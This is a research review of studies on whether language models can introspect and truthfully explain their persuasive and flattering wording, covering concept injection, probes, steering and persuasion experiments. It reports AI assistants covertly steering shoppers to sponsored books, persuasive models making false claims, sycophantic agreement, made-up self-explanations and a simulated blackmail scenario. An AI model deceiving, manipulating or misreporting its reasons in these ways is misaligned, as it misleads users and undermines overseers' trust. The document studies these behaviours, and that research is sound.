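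Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw something similar inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, before the last few layers cut it sharply. A model's statement that it notices nothing is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to notice. Prompt wording also had large and inconsistent effects. The document about introspection that helped the Qwen model reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

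### Noticing something without knowing what it is

In the table, the open models detected injections far more often than they correctly named what had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald found that 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected.

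Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model does produce the right word, they argue, it does so because the steering is still pushing it towards that word. Three further results support this:

- When they stopped steering before the answer began, Qwen noticed injections about as often but, for injections in the later layers, mentioned the right concept much less.
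- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.
- Placing the concept word in the model's earlier reply improved naming more than noticing.

They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a person correctly senses that something happened but makes up the account of what it was.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have opposing evidence. They stopped steering before asking their question, and they gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts to choose from. With the most favourable prompt, its late layers picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Some information about the content had clearly remained after steering stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information could make a word more likely without the model recognising that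 word as the injected one, which is the same problem as with "love".

Someone reading the model's answer might also guess the injected concept if the answer keeps drifting towards it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) identifies only one earlier study in which a truly independent observer read the model's visible output, and that study concerned a sampling setting, not an injected concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a way to separate the possible errors by injecting a concept while a model is shown a plain grey image, and scoring separately whether it notices the injection, names the concept and claims to see it.

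### The reality check

Some of the "yes" answers may reflect a general readiness to agree. At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections best, Lederman and Mahowald asked it absurd questions during injections. It said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It said "yes" more often to the real question, so a readiness to agree doesn't explain all of those answers. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

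In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel raise two broader objections. One is that a model may not need to read its own activations to succeed in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Ji-An's team sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words alone, before the model had processed them in context, and the classifiers did as well as the model or better. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label.

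They found the same weakness in a test of whether models can tell if they are relying on their own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt. Llama 3 70B chose the correct label out of three 46% of the time in one version of the test and 54% in another. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%, respectively.

Concept injection avoids this objection, because the text is identical with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought anyway.

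That mistake is understandable, since the models could only choose between an injection and nothing. It is more damaging that they still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart when Singh and colleagues added a third option, manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The instruction to be obsessed was visible in the prompt. The researchers couldn't test Claude this way because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

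They add that even a perfect score wouldn't prove introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but like a smoke alarm, it would respond to a condition without representing anything about itself.

### The parts of the network that produce the report

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection leads Gemma to say "yes". By default, "gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "no". A very large number of features in earlier layers each respond weakly to certain injections, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the injected concept depended on largely different parts of the network.

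Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that is harder to pass by guessing. They showed a model ten labelled words and added a concept vector to the activations at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and the researchers scored only its first token. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B found the right word in 54% of trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers added no vector, the models correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of trials, respectively.

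The researchers then looked for the responsible attention heads, which compare a token with earlier keys and bring in the matching values. In each model, they selected 32 "gate heads", about 3 to 4% of the total, that strongly affected whether the model reported an injection at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which word it named. When the researchers set the gate heads to their values from an injection at one word and the router heads to theirs from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' word in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their uninjected values made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the injection's location.

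This answers some of the objections. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help the model pick the right word out of ten. The model can't infer the location from its own answer, because it hasn't written one yet, and a classifier given only the text can't find the location either.

Zou and colleagues only partly answer the objection about unusual states. When they injected random patterns of the same strength, the models found the right word in less than 7% of trials, so a large disturbance alone isn't enough. But they used only the 300 concepts that worked best from each model's English vocabulary and didn't select the random patterns in the same way, so the comparison makes concepts in general look more detectable than they are. They also replaced a word in the list with the concept word, without any injection, and the models rarely picked it out. That is a much weaker suggestion than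 telling a model that it is obsessed with something. They didn't report a test like the gaslight condition, and they injected the concepts in the first few layers, where changing the activations is similar to changing the input.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Zou and colleagues consider detecting an unusual internal state to be a form of introspection, provided the report isn't a direct translation of that state, and they argue that the gate heads show an intermediate step. Singh and colleagues could reply that an intermediate step doesn't turn detection into introspection. The experiments show that information about a model's activations can reach its answer by a route that an outside reader can't follow, but not that the model represents that information as being about itself.

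### From a planted concept to a reassuring sentence

Suppose a chatbot tells the student with depression that many people feel this way, and the student asks why it said that. The cause might be the student's tone, an instruction in the system prompt, or a tendency learned in post-training. To identify the right cause through introspection, the model would have to do several things that concept injection doesn't test.

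To detect its own persuasive tactics, a model would need to detect an influence that isn't unusual. In experiments, researchers inject a pattern that doesn't fit the context, and models seem to detect it because it is out of place. Reassuring an unhappy student is normal for a chatbot, so a mechanism that detects anomalies may miss it. A habit from post-training is also part of the weights and affects every reply, so the model has no activations without the habit for comparison.

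The influence would also have to be in a part of the processing that the model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studied which internal representations models can put into words. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post about the research, the researchers argue that models can report and deliberately reason with a privileged set of representations but can't access most of their processing. Even a strong influence may go unreported. Zou and colleagues found that the concepts their models located well stood out less for the size of the changes they caused than for how closely those changes matched what the gate heads were reading.

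A model that detected an influence would still have to identify it, and Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that it might default to a common, pleasant answer, the equivalent of "apple". For a question about reassurance, that answer could well be "I wanted to help". The model would also have to identify the source, because the student wants to know whether the reassurance came from the chatbot's instructions, its training or something the student wrote. The models in the gaslight test couldn't even tell an instruction in their prompt from direct tampering.

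The hardest step is going from detecting an internal state to showing that it caused the output. A model could correctly report that it had represented the student's distress when it wrote the sentence, but that wouldn't show that the distress led to the reassurance, because the model might have reassured a cheerful student too. Settling this requires comparing the two cases, and a single set of activations doesn't contain that comparison. Plunkett and colleagues' models, which reported how heavily they weighted a flat's features, came closer to identifying influences, but they described stable preferences rather than what had shaped a particular reply.

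In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model's report depended on an internal state, but its explanation was made up. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the concept after the forced answer didn't have this effect, so the claim depended on the model's earlier activations. But when the model explained why the word had come to mind, it never mentioned the actual reason, that Lindsey had put it there.

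## Whether stated tactics match what the model wrote and what changed minds

Lindsey knew that Claude's explanation of "bread" was made up because he had forced the word into its answer. Persuasion researchers can also check a model's explanations against independent evidence, without looking inside the model. They can give it a known reason to favour one option, count the tactics in its replies and measure what people then choose.

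### A bookshop with random sponsors

Salvi and colleagues ran an experiment much like the invented bookshop. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to browse a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and pick one to receive afterwards. Some participants used a search page, and others used a chat assistant running on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Whenever the assistant searched the catalogue, it received five books, and the software marked one of them at random as sponsored. The search page had the same proportion of sponsored books.

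Putting the sponsored books first made little difference. On the search page, 22.4% of participants chose one, compared with the 20% expected from random picks. When the assistant showed the sponsored book first, with descriptions taken from the catalogue, 26.8% chose one. A third group used an assistant that wrote its own descriptions and was told to steer shoppers towards the sponsored book without admitting it. In this group, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, and the five models were about equally effective.

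Participants could then swap their book for a dollar, and those in the third group kept it about as often as everyone else. Only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias, although those who did could usually say which books the assistant had favoured.

The researchers had three newer language models label every description for 11 tactics to find out how the assistants persuaded people. They counted a tactic only when all three models agreed. One tactic was adding caveats or warnings. The first example in the instructions was a book described as well written, "though some readers found the pacing slow", which is almost exactly what the invented assistant said about the saga.

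The table shows the six most relevant tactics. The middle column gives the difference between how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and in descriptions of other books. The last column gives an estimate of how much more likely a shopper was to choose the sponsored book when the assistant used the tactic entirely in that book's favour than when it treated all the books alike.

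| Tactic | Sponsored books minus others | Link with choosing the sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | +96 points | no clear link |
| Relating the book to the shopper's tastes | +65 points | +11.8 points |
| Claims of acclaim that nobody could verify | +43 points | no clear link |
| Popularity as a selling point | +33 points | no clear link |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 points | +18.9 points |
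| Caveats and warnings | −55 points | +20.9 points |

### What random sponsorship rules out

Suppose a shopper in this experiment had asked why the assistant mentioned a book's slow pace, and the assistant had said readers should know about it. Salvi and colleagues didn't study explanations like this one, but their results show what is wrong with it.

The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were on average just as slow, as long and as well reviewed as the others. An assistant that mentioned every drawback readers should know about would have included caveats equally often for both groups. But caveats appeared 55 percentage points more often in descriptions of books without a sponsor, a difference that the books' merits can't explain.

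The stated reason might still be partly true of a particular book. If the saga is slow, that could explain why the caveat was about its pace and not its length, but not why the saga got a caveat at all when the sponsored book didn't.

We can also work out roughly how often a caveat depended on sponsorship. If 60% of unsponsored books had caveats and 5% of sponsored ones did, then at least 55 of every 60 caveats about unsponsored books would have been missing if those books had been sponsored. The actual rates may be different, but because no rate can exceed 100%, a gap of 55 points means that at least 55% of these caveats depended on the book being unsponsored. A shopper who knew only these figures should therefore think that any given caveat about an unsponsored book would probably have been left out if the book had been sponsored, though they couldn't tell which caveats were the exceptions.

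The experiment shows only that sponsorship, or something that went with it, caused the difference. The sponsored book also usually came first in the list the assistant received, so a tendency to praise the first item may have contributed. Salvi and colleagues report almost no difference in wording when the assistant had no instructions to persuade, and conclude that models without a persuasive aim describe products alike. But that assistant was showing catalogue descriptions, so the result confirms only that the random assignment worked.

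Still, the instructions mattered. In a later version where the assistant was told to persuade subtly, the gap in caveats shrank from 55 to 38 points, even though the books were in the same order. Fully separating the effects of order and instructions would require an assistant that wrote its own descriptions without being told to favour anything.

### Testing other stated reasons

Anyone who can rerun a conversation can apply the same method to other explanations:

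1. Work out what the stated reason predicts, and find another possible cause that predicts something different.
2. Change only the detail that separates the two, and start a new conversation for each run.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which version they are reading record whether each reply contains the tactic.
4. Compare how often the tactic appears in each version.

The shop's promotion of the sea story and the order of the books are both plausible causes of the remark about the saga. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

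| Change | Readers should know | The shop promotes the sea story | The saga comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove complaints about pace from the saga's reviews | The caveat disappears | The saga still gets a caveat, perhaps about something else | The saga still gets a caveat |
| Promote the saga instead | The saga keeps its caveat | The caveat moves to the sea story | The saga keeps its caveat |
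| List the saga first | The saga keeps its caveat | The saga keeps its caveat | The caveat moves to the sea story |

Real results may be mixed, because causes can work together. For example, the promotion might determine which book gets a caveat, while the reviews determine the content of that caveat.

The method also works for compliments and simplifications. If a model says it praised a business plan because the plan was well thought out, we can give it a careless plan and see whether it still praises it. If it says it kept an answer simple because the user seemed new to the subject, an expert can ask the same question and see whether the answer is still simple. Smaller effects take more replies to detect. Fewer than 20 replies per version are usually enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from 5%, but distinguishing 30% from 20% takes about 300.

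A test like this can mislead if the change also makes the stated reason better or worse. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The odds that a model acknowledged the other person's view, for instance by saying it could see why someone would think that, were 68% higher when it argued for a wrong answer than for a correct one.

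Anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer to a two-choice question is right, so their view deserves more acknowledgement. A model that shows more sympathy when arguing for a wrong answer is therefore not necessarily covering for a weak case. Assigning the answers at random changed the merits of both sides, so a model that said "I acknowledged your point because it was a good one" could be telling the truth. Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem because sponsorship changed nothing about the books.

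A single reply can show that a model treated two options differently, but not whether it would have done so with a different sponsor or whether the reply changed the reader's choice. In the bookshop experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book without any persuasive descriptions. So of every 61 people who chose one after the assistant tried to persuade them, up to 27 might have done so anyway, and we can't identify them from a single transcript.

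### Which tactics changed choices and opinions

Praise was the assistants' most common tactic in the bookshop, but caveats about the other books and thin descriptions of them predicted choices best. Praise may still have influenced choices, but this is hard to tell because the assistants praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, leaving few without praise for comparison.

Salvi and colleagues warn that these links may not be causal. They randomly assigned the instructions, but the assistants chose their own tactics in response to each shopper. An assistant might have offered more caveats to undecided shoppers, who might also have been easier to persuade. The links also weakened when the researchers accounted for features such as the length and confidence of the descriptions. Caveats and thin descriptions still had fairly large estimated effects, of 14 and 17 points, but neither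 was quite statistically significant.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on political persuasion. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the researchers tested how well 19 language models could change people's views on 707 political issues. They measured each participant's agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared people who had talked to a persuasive model with people who hadn't.

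The researchers tested several factors that might make a model more persuasive. Personalising the conversation to the participant added only 0.43 points on average. Using ten times as much computing power to pre-train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. For open models, generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and using the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive added 2.3 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

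The two versions were thought to be about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training. If a user asked the newer version why it had argued so effectively, it could cite the arguments in the conversation. But OpenAI's training decisions probably explain why it was more persuasive than the older version.

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to the participant's moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique that draws on people's own experiences, both did worse than that basic instruction.

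Across the eight strategies, the more factual claims the models made, the more they changed people's minds. The average correlation was 0.77, with a very wide margin of error (0.09 to 0.99). A model told to tell stories could therefore report its tactic correctly but be wrong about what persuaded the reader, which might have been the facts in the stories. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else, such as how knowledgeable the model seemed, could explain some of the link.

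Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate:

- When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other strategies.
- The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower than the older version's.
- Choosing the reply that seemed most persuasive lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

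The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) considers it good news that evidence and argument work better than psychological tricks. He also compares the false claims to bullshit, since a model trying to persuade may choose claims for how they sound.

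These results complicate a common explanation: "I gave you those figures so that you could judge for yourself." Logical appeals were the most common tactic in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of everyday conversations, so models will often have reason to say something like this. The explanation may correctly identify an effective tactic, but to support the model's claim about its aim, we would also need to check that the figures are true. We could then ask whether the model would have included equally good figures that favoured the other side.

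By contrast, Jones and colleagues labelled persuasive tactics in 3,563 conversations and found that flattery was the best predictor of whether a model would change someone's answer. But models might have complimented people who were already changing their minds, and they did flatter people more when the person and the model had agreed from the start. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at each model's opening message and accounted for how the person had opened the conversation. The odds of changing someone's answer were still 2.5 times as high when that message contained flattery, but only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it was the cause.

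Manipulative wording isn't a reliable sign that a reply changed someone's mind either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), models used such wording in 30.3% of replies about public policy when researchers explicitly steered them towards it, and in 8.8% when the steering was less explicit. Appeals to fear were among the most common kinds. Some kinds were linked to changes in belief, but the results were mixed.

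Caveats about rival books best predicted persuasion in one study, factual claims in another and flattery in a third. The difference may partly come from what the researchers chose to label, but there's little reason to expect one tactic to work best everywhere. A model's explanation that "statistics convince people" is a general theory that might hold for a political argument and fail for someone choosing a novel.

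### Persuading without working out what the reader thinks

Models also explain their wording by citing the reader's state of mind, as in "I sensed you were worried, so I reassured you." This implies that the model worked out how the person felt and chose its words to change that feeling. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether successful persuasion requires this kind of planning.

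Researchers designed a game in which a persuader tries to get another player to choose one of three policy proposals. The other player is missing four of the nine facts about the proposals' effects. To win, the persuader has to reveal two of the missing facts that favour its proposal and withhold others that would make a different proposal more attractive. Revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 7.5% of the time. In half the conditions, the persuader could see what the other player knew and wanted, and in the rest it had to ask or guess.

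In the first experiment, the opponent was a bot that answered questions honestly but never volunteered information, and only facts could change its choice. People played the bot's part in the second experiment with assigned preferences, and in the third with their own. The table compares OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders.

| Opponent | o3, state hidden | People, state hidden | o3, state shown | People, state shown |
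|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 failed when it had to find out what the bot knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. With human opponents, it asked even fewer questions about what they knew or wanted, averaging 0.4 per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third, but it still did at least as well as the human persuaders.

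Perhaps o3 didn't need to ask because people volunteered what they wanted. But if it had used that information to choose its facts carefully, those facts should have persuaded the bot too. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of the second experiment's games with hidden preferences. Some of the gap between people and the bot arose because the bot never changed its choice when two proposals were equally good, whereas people sometimes accepted the persuader's favourite. The rest may be due to rhetoric, or to persuaders changing what people cared about.

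The evidence has limits. The researchers had to exclude many games because players didn't start with the choice their preferences implied, which left as few as 18 games in one condition. The bot's unhelpfulness may have hurt o3 in particular, and o3's failure could reflect poor planning or memory rather than a poor grasp of other minds. Models newer than o3, which dates from 2025, may also do better.

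Still, a successful reassurance is no evidence that the model had detected a worry. The model could have been reassuring readers by default, and this one happened to need it. Personalisation also made messages only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that general arguments can persuade people without much tailoring.

The explanation could still be true, especially if the user had written "I'm worried". The prompt would then state the worry, and o3 did very well when it was given the other player's state. To test the explanation, we could remove the worried sentence and ask the same question again. If the reassurance appears just as often, that sentence wasn't needed to produce it.

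### Nobody seems to have asked the persuaders

These experiments show what persuasive models wrote and, less certainly, what changed people's minds, but the researchers didn't ask the models to explain their tactics. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that checks models' answers about which tactics they used to persuade someone, or why.

Two projects come close to testing whether a model's stated tactics match what it wrote and what changed minds. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a model with a hidden incentive received three randomly chosen manipulative tactics at each turn and could select one or none before replying. Researchers could compare its selections with its replies, but even a perfect match would show only that the model followed its own plan, like the card sorters who did what they had just said they would do. It wouldn't show whether a model can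 explain a message afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users. Its survey asks the users being persuaded, not the model, whether the advice was biased and whether they changed their own approach.

Models would probably do best at naming their tactics. In Salvi and colleagues' study, the labels that three models agreed on for a sample of 75 book descriptions closely matched those of two human researchers, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on average. But those models were given definitions and were labelling text by other models, so they might be less accurate, or less candid, about their own. Some tactics are also hard for anyone to identify. In Jones and colleagues' study, people agreed least about which statements were misleading, and a language model had difficulty with that category too. Misleading statements are among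 the tactics that users would most want a model to disclose.

A direct test could use the bookshop experiment almost unchanged. After each conversation, researchers would ask the assistant which tactics it had used, why it had treated the books differently and what had probably swayed the shopper. They could check the stated tactics against the labelled text, and the stated reasons against the random assignment of sponsorship. To check the assistant's account of what swayed the shopper, they would need to randomize individual tactics, such as whether the assistant gave a caveat. A second model would act as the observer, answering the same questions from the transcript alone.

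The answers could matter to shoppers, but a correct statement of the aim may not protect them. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the assistant would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. The researchers suggest that people saw the label but didn't recognise the assistant's arguments as persuasion. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale.

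The bookshop's persuasive assistants had orders never to mention sponsorship, so a false answer might only show that they were following instructions. To learn whether an assistant can identify the cause of its wording, the researchers would first need to let it answer freely.

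## What measurements inside models show about flattery and persuasion

Even an assistant that is free to answer honestly could be wrong about why it chose its words. Researchers can instead look for the cause by measuring the model's activations as it writes or by changing them. A measurement can show that the activations contain some information, such as the user's mood, but researchers have to change the activations to show that this information affected the words.

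The bookshop assistant said it had mentioned the saga's slow pace to give a balanced picture. Evidence from inside the model would count strongly against this explanation if a pattern representing the shop's promotion of the sea story was active as the assistant wrote the remark, and removing that pattern made the remark disappear. Existing studies of flattery and persuasion provide parts of this evidence, but none provides all of it for a single persuasive message.

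### Reading persuasion from a transcript

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes for three properties of a conversation: whether the persuasion was succeeding, whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and the other person's personality. They used GPT-4o to write the training conversations, about 100 for each category, and fitted the probes to the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it processed them. They then tested the probes on conversations between AI agents and on real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

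The success probe often detected the moment when persuasion succeeded or failed. In one charity conversation, its estimate dropped sharply when the person said, "I just can't see doing that." The estimate rose when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes, so the probe was partly responding to politeness. Across the charity conversations, the probe was most accurate around the middle, when people usually said whether they would give.

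The strategy probe is harder to assess because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a persuader was using. Their agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore compared the probe's overall mix of strategies with that of GPT-4.1 Nano. No method did best on every personality trait.

These probes show what Llama can recognise in a finished conversation. They don't show why the persuader wrote it, because Llama didn't write any of the conversations, and the persuaders in the charity set were people, whose reasons can't be found in Llama's activations. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect probes to be most useful on a model that is doing the persuading. Even then, the evidence would be correlational. If a probe detected an appeal to credibility just before the bookshop assistant wrote "some readers find it slow", that would contradict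 a claim that other readers' opinions played no part in the wording. It wouldn't contradict the claim about balance, because an assistant could cite other readers to be balanced.

A probe that accurately detects flattery could even be picking up a pattern that reduces it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied patterns that reliably distinguish text showing a trait from text without it. Adding such a pattern to a model's activations often strengthens the trait, as expected. But in all three models they tested, they found patterns that detected a trait well and consistently weakened it when added.

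### Agreement and praise have different internal patterns

Steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activations, can test for causes directly. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues used it in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) to see whether different kinds of sycophancy share a mechanism. They gave models simple sums and factual questions, along with a user's claim about the answer, and used only questions that the model answered correctly without the claim.

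The researchers call it sycophantic agreement when the model agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement when it agrees with a user who says 6. Sycophantic praise means exaggerated compliments such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right. To find the pattern for each behaviour, they averaged the activations from replies that showed it, then subtracted the average for replies that didn't.

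In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the patterns for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The pattern for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. So the model can write "Yes, that's right" in two different internal states that look the same to the user.

The researchers then steered with each pattern. The table shows the average changes across layers, in percentage points.

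| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The table is weaker evidence than it seems that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. Before steering, Qwen agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the wrong ones, so strengthening a general tendency to agree could have raised only sycophantic agreement, and weakening it would have lowered almost only genuine agreement. The researchers strengthened sycophantic agreement and weakened genuine agreement, so a single tendency could have produced much the same numbers.

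A harder test, using questions that people often get wrong, is more convincing. Even without steering, Qwen endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, so both kinds of agreement could rise or fall. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement about 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9.

The separation between praise and agreement doesn't have this problem. Sycophantic agreement had plenty of room to rise when the researchers strengthened praise, but it barely changed in Qwen. But the evidence about praise comes from artificial examples, made by adding compliments to replies. The researchers also didn't distinguish deserved compliments from undeserved ones, a distinction that would matter to a user who suspects flattery.

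Suppose a model says, "I agreed because you were right." To contradict this, researchers would have to find the sycophantic pattern in that reply and show that the model stops agreeing when they remove it. If the question was a sum, they could more easily ask it again without the user's claim. The internal test would be more valuable for questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether a poem or a business plan is good, but a pattern found with sums may not carry over to them. The pattern may also partly represent that the user's claim is false, since sycophantic agreement in the experiments always involved a false claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the pattern relates to honesty and deception.

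Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement further into factual and opinion cases. In the factual cases, the model corrected a user's mistake and then gave in when the user objected. In the opinion cases, it began neutral and then adopted the user's view. The internal patterns for the two were very similar in Gemma 3 12B (similarity of 0.84) but not in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.11). Steering Llama with the opinion pattern changed how often it gave in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while steering with the factual pattern changed this by only 19.

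The same explanation could therefore be more accurate for one model than for another. "I tend to go along with what people say" would describe a largely shared mechanism in Gemma but conflate two different ones in Llama. Models learned the word "agree" from people, so it may not correspond to a single mechanism inside them.

Models may have no single internal pattern for persuasion in general. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, steered the small model Qwen2.5-7B with patterns for sycophancy and other traits, including one they had built from examples of persuasion attempts. They then had a simulated user express doubt about various claims, without telling the model to persuade the user. None of the patterns reliably made the model argue for the claims more often.

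Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments raised the share of conspiracy claims it argued for from 23% to 59%, even though the researchers used harmless topics and left out arguments written to deceive. Steering the model with an internal persuasion pattern did not have this effect. The researchers tested only one small model, and another pattern or steering strength might have worked. Still, the result suggests that training can make a model more inclined to persuade in a way that's hard to trace to one pattern. Such a model could truthfully say that nobody had told it to persuade anyone, and researchers looking for a persuasion pattern might not find one.

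### Warmth before the first word

Flattery and reassurance often depend on tone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied internal patterns related to emotion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern, or emotion vector, for each emotion, such as "loving", "hostile" or "desperate".

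They then gave Claude eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone. One user had been fired after 15 years, another complained that Claude's last answer was useless, and a third had to write a boring report on sales figures. In all eight cases, the "loving" pattern was substantially stronger just before Claude began its reply than at the end of the user's message. The strength of the emotion patterns just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their strength in its first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for their strength at the end of the user's message.

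The pattern also strengthened for the person with the boring report and for someone who had just learned that honey never spoils, so some of the warmth seems to be Claude's default. An explanation such as "I was warm because you sounded upset" could still be partly true, because distress might strengthen the pattern further.

The emotion patterns also affect what Claude writes. In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a chess-style Elo score. Steering with "blissful" while Claude processed some of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would go from choosing an activity half the time to choosing it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

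The researchers also found that strengthening patterns such as "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, and suppressing them made it harsher. An explanation such as "I was trying to be kind" could therefore correctly describe the tone behind a reply but omit that the same tone had made Claude less willing to disagree.

Some of the effects on behaviour are large. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, cite the paper's result from a simulated company where Claude could blackmail someone. Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, while doing the reverse lowered it to zero.

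Steering shows what a pattern can do when researchers strengthen or suppress it, but not how much it contributed to an ordinary reply. To test an explanation for one reassuring sentence, they would have to suppress the "loving" pattern in that same conversation, generate the reply many times, and count how often the reassurance disappeared. They would also need to suppress unrelated patterns to check whether any disturbance of that size had the same effect.

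The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that the patterns represent concepts of emotions rather than emotions themselves. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no such changes in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything either. So if Claude says "I felt concerned about you", these results might support the idea that a representation of concern shaped the wording, but not that Claude felt concerned.

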